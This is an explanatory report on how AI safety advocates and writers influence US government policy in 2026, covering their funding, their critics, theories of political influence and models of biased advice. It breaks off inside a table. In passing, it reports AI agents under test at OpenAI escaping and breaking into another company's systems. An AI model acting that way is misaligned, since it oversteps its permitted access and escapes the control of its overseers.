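# How AI Safety Advocates and Writers Influence Government Policy, and How to Judge Their Conflicts of Interest

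## Who the advocates are and what is claimed about them

AI safety advocates are people outside government who argue that governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence because it could do catastrophic harm, in the extreme case by escaping human control. They include writers, researchers, campaigners, donors and some of the people who build the technology. Observers in Washington have argued about the advocates' influence on governments since at least 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 the argument became an open political fight.

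Trump administration officials have criticized effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and whose donors funded much of the AI safety field. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology dangerous. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", mocking its work on animal welfare, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Agence France-Presse, in the Khaleej Times, 2026). *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (Mother Jones,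 2026) reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and predicted that the people behind them would turn out to be working for others who do not wish the country well.

Members of Congress also wanted to meet with advocates. Nate Soares, co-author of the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. When he arranged to see one representative that autumn, he said, about six came through the room asking how much time was left and what they should do. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Senator Bernie Sanders called a private briefing for senators of both parties with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing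 on AI dangers*. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and said they would seek out outside experts, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Two events prompted this interest. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning of human extinction.

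### The people, the groups and the money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, is the best-known of the writers and has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how AI might develop, testified to a Senate subcommittee in the same season as Soares's meeting. So did the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. RAND, a far older research institute, is part of the dispute because of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. An unnamed former defence official told Fox News that Matheny had deliberately placed people who share his fears in government posts (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*). A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny wants talented young people to enter public service and values a wide range of views.

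Campaign groups ask for particular laws. Several appeared in Washington in 2023, and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced their money. The Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first lobbyist, took grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It also gave $2.7 million to the think tank Rethink Priorities, which funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Eric Gastfriend, by contrast, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and the AI Policy Institute started on money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, though the founders of both had once organised effective altruist student groups. Yáñez-Richards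 (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, as another of effective altruism's main backers.

Some leaders of AI companies also call for rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to the New York Times report *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, carried by The Straits Times.

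Technology investors and a number of companies oppose all or most AI regulation. Their largest political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections if it acts independently of candidates' campaigns). It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal for a candidate the super PAC opposes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, is the most prominent critic of the safety camp. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser, runs Innovation Council Action, which supports the president's AI agenda.

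The sides in the debate over AI rules are not clearly divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the backers of Leading the Future, while the company says in public that it welcomes oversight. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI and others have at times warned privately against steps they considered too burdensome. Some people who want rules come from outside effective altruism and the left. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told a House roundtable that he did not think AI would kill everyone but that the government should seriously fund safety research, according to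 the Office of Rep. Min.

### Effective altruism and its ties to AI safety

The movement grew out of a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, and that distance should make no difference to the duty, so people ought to give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to measure what charities achieve. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement became concerned with AI through longtermism, the view that the survival and welfare of future generations deserve great moral weight, and through its heavy overlap with the online rationalist community around Yudkowsky. This history comes from an Agence France-Presse outline published in The Standard, a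 Hong Kong newspaper.

Advocates' ties to the AI industry are personal as well as intellectual. Karnofsky was once Dario Amodei's roommate. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Sam Bankman-Fried, who championed the movement and was an early investor in Anthropic, is serving 25 years for fraud. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

AI safety is still only part of what effective altruists do. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Agence France-Presse that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer answered the administration by citing GiveWell's figures that donors have given $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, saving an estimated 340,000 lives. His reply is a fair defence of the movement's character,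 but it is irrelevant to whether the part that works on AI has too much influence in Washington.

### Three claims, often made as one

Critics of the advocates treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The influence claim is that advocates change what governments do. The disproportion claim is that they have more influence than one would expect from their numbers, money, knowledge or public support. The corruption claim is that what they stand to gain distorts their advice.

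The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, the fullest statement of the critics' case, combines all three claims. It alleges that a network of effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident and the Coxon resignation to gain "inordinate influence". The article mostly documents ties, such as past jobs, shared funders and donations to the same committees. These ties are relevant to the corruption claim but are weak evidence of influence. The article also notes that Representative Ted Lieu introduced a "kill switch" bill two days after the companies disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and quotes his press release, which cites the break-in as the reason. That timing fits a lawmaker reacting to the news at least as well as it fits a campaign.

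Critics who think interests corrupt the advice differ on which interests are at work. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President J.D. Vance suggesting that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, and Sacks describing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". (Regulatory capture means steering public rules towards the private interests of the regulated industry.) The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, believes the motive is control over AI. Budowich believes it is party politics. From the left, Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

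Mowshowitz argues that AI companies are unlikely to be spreading fear of extinction as marketing, because they discourage their staff from discussing it and the most worried employees feel they must resign before they can speak. The argument has some force, though a company might well want to control a message that it also profits from. It also doesn't apply to donors and campaign groups.

Claims that an advocate has influence, has disproportionate influence, or is corrupt need separate evidence, because one can be true when another is false. A trade association that lobbies for ten years and wins one amendment has influence, but nobody would call that influence disproportionate or, on that ground alone, corrupt. If an executive's shareholdings bias all of their testimony but legislators ignore it, the corruption claim is true and the influence claim is false. Disproportionate influence requires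 some influence, though not much, and it doesn't require corruption. A volunteer with nothing to gain who gets one sentence into a statute has had more effect than would be expected of one person.

Proving all three claims would not show that the advice is wrong, either. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in a lock company single-handedly persuades a ministry to replace its old locks. The old locks may still be faulty, and someone has to examine them to find out. Similarly, only technical evidence about AI systems can settle how dangerous they are.

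### Influence as a difference

In this report, influence means the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the advocate. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so every claim of influence relies on an estimate.

The estimate can easily go wrong, as shown by a Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks that Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (10 September 2026) reported, citing people close to the talks, that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But Thune had described the bill to Reuters in July, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*, and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) said it was already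 in the works. The resignation therefore cannot have started the bill, though it may have sped it up or improved its chances.

The evidence that attention changed is better. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found lawmakers occupied with other things. A week later, dozens were calling for action, but the House leadership showed no urgency. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior Democrat said that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

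People can also influence policy by preventing action, which is harder to notice. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that, in an earlier round of the debate, Representative Jay Obernolte called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, and said his colleagues had become more sceptical of the danger. If those conversations kept a licensing law from being written, they influenced policy just as a book that led to such a law would have.

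### Disproportionate to what?

The word "disproportionate" has no meaning until someone names the yardstick. Four are in common use, and they disagree.

The head-count test is behind phrases such as the "small army" of effective altruists that Politico described in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. It is the least useful test, because specialists are always few and any adviser a lawmaker listens to will fail it, including those who work for industry.

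Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks has alleged a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. If that sum is right, the advocates have about as much influence as that much money usually buys, and the complaint should be about wealth in politics. Their influence is surprising relative to their spending only if their opponents outspend them. The totals are hard to compare because Open Philanthropy's $330 million was spent against AI harms in general, while Leading the Future's $125 million is for elections.

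Expertise predicts that a few people will matter a great deal. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, Belfield lists five conditions under which such networks persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
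- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- Respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts arrive early, or while the matter is still technical.
- They are more credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield judged that AI researchers met these conditions in 2020 and expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became political. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so this is a view from inside the community. Also, people who are skilled at building AI systems are not necessarily skilled at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

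Polls suggest, contrary to the head count, that the advocates have too little influence. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Wiblin, who works for the advocacy side, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. By those numbers, Congress is doing less than voters want, since it has passed no such law. But voters consider many other issues more important. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise.

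Representative Brad Sherman's office states that he developed *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, which would fund federal research into AI systems that form their own goals, in consultation with Soares. By head count, one writer's influence on a federal bill is plainly disproportionate, but judged against the polls it is not. Judged by expertise, the answer depends on whether one accepts Soares as an expert, which is a large part of what the two camps disagree about.

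### Bills, orders and rules

Introducing a bill, as Sherman did, achieves little by itself. Any member of Congress can do it, and most bills never get out of committee. To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate with the same wording, and in the Senate that usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president may then veto it, and an override needs two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November 2026 elections. That leaves them four Senate votes short of ending debate, and 11 senators and at most 40 representatives short of overriding Trump. Members of Congress can also attach provisions to spending and defence bills that a president would find hard to veto, question officials and executives under oath, and hold up nominees.

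An executive order needs only the president's signature, so an advocate may need to persuade only a few people. For the same reason, an order is easily reversed. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and in June 2026 he issued two directives that took a more cautious approach, as Klare (2026) describes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. An order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute. When the administration wanted to broadly override state AI laws, it asked Congress through a framework that Smith (2026) examines in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*.

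Agency rules bind people outside the government, within powers that Congress has granted by statute. The agency normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final text, which opponents can challenge in court. Kim (2026), in *Trump proposes putting political goals above objective criteria*, gives an example from outside AI that shows how a rule differs from a presidential order. In August 2025 Trump signed an order telling political appointees to steer federal grants towards his priorities. The following May the White House budget office proposed a 400-page revision of the grant rules that would make that shift mandatory. Because comments on a proposed rule usually go on the public record, researchers can compare what each side asked for with the final rule, which they cannot do for a private meeting with six members of Congress.

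## Theories of how writers and advocates move governments

Scholars disagree about how often lawmakers act on what writers and advocates tell them. Some hold that ideas determine policy in the long run, even against rich opponents. Others hold that organised interests determine policy and that ideas mostly help them justify the result. Both camps make predictions that evidence could contradict.

### Keynes and Hayek on the slow power of ideas

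The economist John Maynard Keynes ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) by describing the power of economists' ideas. He wrote that people who think of themselves as practical are "usually the slaves of some defunct economist". Keynes thought that few people take up a new theory in economics or politics after the age of 25 or 30, so the young adopt it first. Years later, some of them are civil servants, politicians or agitators, and they apply what they learned when young to current problems. Keynes believed that this gradual spread of ideas mattered far more than vested interests did.

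Keynes gave no evidence for this, and as an economist he had an interest in saying that economists rule the world. But the delay he described makes the idea testable. Yudkowsky's essays of the 2000s are old enough to have influenced policy in the way Keynes described, through people who read them as students and now hold office or advise those who do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, so any votes it has already changed were changed by some other route. It would count against Keynes if officials' early reading didn't help predict their decisions after accounting for their party and the industries in their districts.

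Friedrich Hayek opposed Keynes on economics but held a similar view of ideas. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), he called the people who spread them "secondhand dealers in ideas": journalists, teachers, clergy, novelists, and scientists speaking outside their own fields. They pick up a theorist's idea if it fits their general picture of the world, whether or not they can judge its merits, and pass it on to a public that has little other access to expert work. Politicians follow later. Hayek argued that employers can do little to stop this because they hire such people for knowledge they lack themselves, which was how newspapers with capitalist owners came to spread socialist views.

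Hayek thought intellectuals had little power over immediate decisions but great power over longer periods. He also thought they often chose the wrong experts to promote. Most economists had opposed socialism, he wrote, but intellectuals had taken up the views of a minority whose standing in the profession was doubtful. Critics of AI safety make much the same complaint about journalists today. But Hayek attributed his opponents' views to honest conviction, so his account describes large influence without corruption.

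Hayek's evidence is thin because he looked only at countries that had moved towards socialism. He found that intellectuals there had favoured it first, but he left out any country where intellectuals favoured it and policy did not follow. The United States may be such a country. Hayek thought its intellectuals had become as attracted to central planning as German or English ones had been, and that policy would follow in time, but the country never adopted a planned economy. Because his theory sets no time limit, no number of such cases could disprove it, so a fair test would have to fix the period in advance.

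### Expert networks

Governments sometimes need advice much faster than Keynes or Hayek allowed for. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) explained how a small group can supply it. He called such a group an epistemic community, a term Belfield later applied to AI researchers. Its members share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, values that give them a reason to act, and a policy aim.

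The process begins when officials face a problem they do not understand. They may not even know which outcome would suit them. They often ask experts for help only after a crisis, though the experts' own findings can cause the crisis. The experts explain the problem's causes, predict the results of different policies and rule some options out, which narrows the choice before any politician makes it. Some of them later take posts in agencies and advisory bodies, so their influence outlasts the crisis. Haas expected experts to have the most influence where a government is regulating something for the first time and its leaders have no firm views.

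Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to evidence against their beliefs about cause and effect. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. He also reported that atmospheric scientists employed by companies kept to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer even when these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs. This is only one case, but it shows that employers' interests do not always determine what experts say.

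AI safety advocates partly fit the definition. They share values and a policy aim, and many share beliefs about how an AI system could escape control. They are weakest on shared standards of evidence, because experts have not agreed on how to test what a system more capable than any existing one would do. Some well-known AI researchers also dispute the danger. Haas observed that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. By his account, the advocates' expertise should carry less weight with politicians while prominent researchers contradict them.

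To test the theory, Haas proposed comparing countries with and without an active network, and the periods before and after a network became active. If governments acted the same with or without the network, the experts made no difference. Few scholars have followed this advice. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research focused narrowly on scientists and single cases. In Haas's own collection, a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.

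### Problems, policies and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon focused more on timing. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly separate processes, which he called "streams". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who study his framework, explain that he designed it for situations that people can reasonably understand in more than one way.

In the problem stream, officials notice a problem through a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions and revise them for years, and those that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Now and then a disaster or an election opens a policy window, a short period in which all three streams can be joined. Someone still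 has to join them by persuading officials that a particular proposal addresses the problem that now worries them. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time and reputation into an idea in the hope of benefiting later. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics.

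Preparation matters a great deal in this model, because officials whose attention has just shifted don't have time to develop a solution from scratch. Representative Lieu's "kill switch" bill, introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, would fit the model if someone had worked out its main idea beforehand. But policy entrepreneurs don't create the window for action. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, and Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes this to mean that their surroundings matter more than anything they do. An advocate may therefore determine which solution a government adopts without affecting whether it acts.

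The model is easy to apply once a law has passed, since almost any law follows a problem, a proposal and a political change. The case for it would be weaker if solutions drafted from scratch after a shock became law as often as ones that specialists had prepared earlier. Brookings lists as one of the model's limits that it explains change better than stability.

### Organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups have lobbyists and others do not. If a policy benefits everyone in a group, each member gains whether or not they helped to win it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. If the policy is worth V to the whole group and one member receives a fraction F of that value, that member will pay the whole cost C of winning it only if F × V is greater than C.

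A rule that costs five companies $100 million each and benefits 300 million people by $3 each produces a net gain of $400 million. Any of the companies could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop it, but a citizen who counted only personal gain would spend no more than $3 to support it. Olson therefore expected small groups with large stakes to organise more effectively than the public.

Preventing human extinction would benefit everyone, so by Olson's reasoning hardly anyone should pay to lobby for it. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn do, presumably because they value the result far beyond their personal share of the benefit. Olson thought his theory fitted economic lobbies best, and a few rich donors with strong convictions are an exception it can accommodate. A movement that depends on a few donors will tend to work on what those donors care about, which may not match what the public wants.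 Olson would be wrong if large groups regularly organised without such patrons and defeated concentrated industries.

George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. In return it can ask for subsidies, fixed prices or rules that keep new competitors out. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. A lasting rule is evidence against his theory if the industry fought it and the rule reduced the industry's profits without protecting it from rivals.

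In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued instead that lobbying works like a grant that a legislator can spend on only one issue. A legislator cares about several issues but has too little time and too few staff for all of them. When a lobbyist supplies research, draft text, or a count of likely votes for one issue, the legislator can do more on that issue without having changed their mind about anything.

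If this theory is right, lobbyists should spend their time on legislators who already agree with them, and those legislators should then produce more bills, questions and amendments. Evidence that lobbyists mostly visit opponents, who then switch sides, would count against it. (Economists study persuasion by interested advisers separately, in cheap-talk models.) A non-profit with expert staff can give this help as well as a company can. Soares's work with Representative Sherman on a research bill looks like such help if Sherman was already worried about AI, and like persuasion if he was not. The theory also suggests why a few advocates might get bills introduced but seldom passed, since free research helps a willing sponsor but does little to win 60 votes in the Senate.

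### Bootleggers and Baptists

Interests and ideals can also work together. The economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote about this, used the example of laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and the laws raised bootleggers' incomes, as the Independent Institute explains. Even if the two groups never meet, the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the law, and the bootleggers have a financial motive to keep it in place.

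Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that businesses had wanted such protection for centuries. London's weavers, for example, got a provision into Magna Carta that set a standard for cloth woven in the realm. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he argued that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses. By 1999 he held that durable social regulation arises when both kinds of group demand it, according to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014). A long-lived rule that no firm profited from would be evidence against that claim.

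Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm later helped fund Leading the Future, used the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to criticize AI safety advocates in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens society, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm are probably bootleggers too. In his view, the bootleggers usually win, because the law that the reformers obtain gives the big firms a cartel.

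The comparison is a reason to look closer, but it can't show who leads the coalition. A church might campaign for 20 years before any bootlegger notices, or a bootlegger might pay for the church's campaign from the start, and the same two groups would support the law in both cases. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know who acted first, who paid whom, and who got their way when the two groups wanted different wording. A coalition also doesn't show that the rule is bad, just as an adviser's shares don't show that the advice is wrong. Andreessen himself accepted that the arguments need an answer on their merits.

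His own side also fits the pattern. Investors in AI start-ups gain when governments leave AI unregulated, and people who sincerely believe in innovation or in competing with China provide the moral case. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies the theory to deregulation and finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. AI companies that call for rules in public and resist them in private, as OpenAI reportedly has at times, fit the bootlegger's role poorly, because a bootlegger wants the law to pass.

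In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude". One gap is that the 1983 article leaves out voters, as Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes.

### Regulatory capture in AI policy

Most people who allege regulatory capture in AI have Stigler's version in mind, in which established firms seek strict rules to block newcomers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a policy is capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. A policy that serves the public interest is therefore not capture, even if industry lobbied for it. Weak rules, or a lack of rules, can be capture as well as strict ones.

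In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation. At the time, none of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine.

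Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. Their main fear was that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of the three said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another interviewee said that a large company could gain by getting its existing practices written into law, since complying would cost it little while its competitors would have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also cite Cédric O, a former French official and known critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied to have it exempted from the EU's AI Act.

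These are the impressions of a small, non-random group at an early date. The counts show how many people thought a mechanism was important, not how much effect it had. Wei also held a fellowship at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. These ties are a reason to read it with care, although its finding that capture had probably not happened yet would not help anyone trying to alarm the public about industry.

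The study covers only companies, but its list of 15 mechanisms is just as useful for examining their critics. The first two columns below condense the list, and the third applies it to non-profits.

| Mechanism | What a company might do | What a non-profit advocate might do |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Lobby, testify, meet officials | The same, within the limits on lobbying by charities |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall a standards committee, sue an agency repeatedly | The same, usually with less money |
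| Donations, gifts and bribes | Give to campaigns or officials | Charities may not back candidates, but their donors may, and so may super PACs |
| Private threats | Hint at a lawsuit or bad press | Hint at bad press or a hostile campaign |
| Revolving door | Hire officials, or see its staff enter government | The same |
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others | The same |
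| Information management | Withhold or select facts about its products | Select facts, with fewer secrets to withhold |
| Information overload | Flood an agency with similar comments | Organise a mass comment drive |
| Group identity | Send a lobbyist who resembles the official | The same |
| Relationship networks | Use friendships and family ties | The same |
| Status | Rely on executives' fame and technical standing | Rely on the standing of famous scientists |
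| Academic capture | Fund researchers and think tanks | The same, through donors |
| Private regulator capture | Influence auditors and standards bodies | Influence them, or become one |
| Public relations | Advertise | Advertise, publish books and open letters |
| Media capture | Pay for favourable articles | Fund journalists |

A non-profit could use some version of all 15. Non-profits differ most from companies in information management, because companies know things about their models that nobody else does. Outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research narrow that gap a little.

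It is not wrong in itself for companies or non-profits to use these mechanisms. To accuse an advocacy group of something like capture, a critic would have to name the group's private interest, such as grants, jobs or status, and show that the resulting policy harmed the public. Such harm is hard for anyone to show, since the experts Wei asked gave 14 different goals for AI regulation.

### When a few writers should matter most

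These theories imply that a small group will have the most effect when its subject is technical, it has few credible rivals, public attention is low, and a recent event has made officials doubt what they thought they knew. Belfield also lists the first two conditions, but counts prominence as a help. These theories suggest that low attention is better because parties and industries then have less reason to take a position. Haas cites research on cooperation between government agencies in which the specialists' links weakened as their subject became more prominent.

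A shock also draws attention, so the last two conditions are hard to meet together. The best moment for a small group is probably just after a shock, before parties and lobbyists have settled their positions. After that, attention may help the group get its problem onto the agenda, but others may take control of the wording.

The opening that Belfield saw in 2020 has since narrowed. By the autumn of 2026, AI was still a technical subject and there had been recent shocks, but the public was paying attention, experts disagreed openly, and opponents had a well-funded super PAC. If the theories are right, advocates should have had more influence over the text of early, little-noticed measures than over the bills of 2026, even though far more lawmakers were listening to them by then. Evidence that advocates' wording survived better in the prominent bills than in the obscure ones would count against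 the theories.

Olson and Stigler would expect a measure's cost to the companies to matter more. On their view, research funding and voluntary testing should pass fairly easily, while licences and limits on development should fail even after a shock. If Congress imposed an expensive rule that the AI companies all opposed and no other industry stood to gain from, that would be strong evidence for the power of ideas.

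## Models of advice from people with a stake in the outcome

Even if the corruption claim is true of an adviser, an official who knows roughly how the advice is distorted can still learn from it. Economists have worked out how much the official can learn, using simple models in which everyone reasons well and knows what everyone else wants. Neither assumption is realistic, but the models help identify which facts about an adviser matter.

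### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous, and an adviser then warns that it is. How much the official should raise that estimate depends on how likely the adviser would be to give that warning if the system were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe.

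Suppose an adviser with nothing to gain warns 90% of the time if a system is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 200 are dangerous, and the adviser warns about roughly 180 of those and 240 of the 800 safe ones. So 180 of the 420 warnings are right, and a warning should raise the official's belief that the system is dangerous from 20% to about 43%.

The table compares this adviser with two others, using illustrative rates. Real rates would have to come from studies of how money changes advice.

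| Adviser | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The adviser who gains from alarm spots danger as often as the disinterested one, but their warning is almost no evidence of danger because they would probably have given it even if the system were safe. The adviser who loses by warning misses half of the dangerous systems, yet their warning is the strongest evidence because they rarely raise a false alarm. A researcher who gives up company shares to speak may be in this position, and so may a company lobbyist who admits a fault in the company's product.

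The official multiplies the prior odds of danger, here 1 to 4, by the ratio between the two warning rates, which is 3 for the disinterested adviser, 1.125 for the one who gains from alarm and 10 for the one who loses by warning. An adviser's financial interest would justify believing the opposite of what they say, as people sometimes do, only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the adviser warned more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones.

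An official can also learn from an adviser's silence. If the adviser who gains from alarm warned about 99% of dangerous systems instead of 90%, the absence of a warning would cut the official's belief that a system is dangerous to about 1%. The reverse holds for a company that profits from reassurance, so the official should give little weight to its promise that a model is safe and a great deal to its admission that a model is dangerous.

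### Why biased advisers can only be vague

Advocates also tell officials how strict a rule should be, which takes more than a yes or a no. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much detail an adviser can convey through what economists call cheap talk, where making a claim has no direct consequences for the adviser and the listener cannot check it.

In the simplest version of their model, the right strictness for a rule is a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a ban), and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The official wants the rule to match it, while the adviser wants a rule that is stricter by a fixed amount, b, which the official knows. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one they want.

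Exact advice cannot last under these conditions. If the official took numbers at face value, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 who knew that the right level was 0.40 would say 0.45. An official who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would say 0.50, and so on. Coarse advice such as "light", "moderate" or "strict" can last because an adviser who exaggerates has to move up a whole category, which may take the rule further than even the adviser wants.

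The official responds to each category by choosing its midpoint. When the right level lies exactly on the boundary between two categories, the adviser must be indifferent between the two resulting rules, because otherwise they would misreport cases near the boundary. The adviser's ideal rule, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. As *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out, this makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because w must be positive, the number of distinct credible messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

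If the adviser's bias b is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser can use at most three categories. With N categories, 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1, and it is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four. The cut-points between the three categories are near 0.13 and 0.47. The official sets the rule at the midpoint of whichever category the adviser reports, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Credible messages | Cut-points | Official's average squared error |
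|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact number | None needed | 0 |
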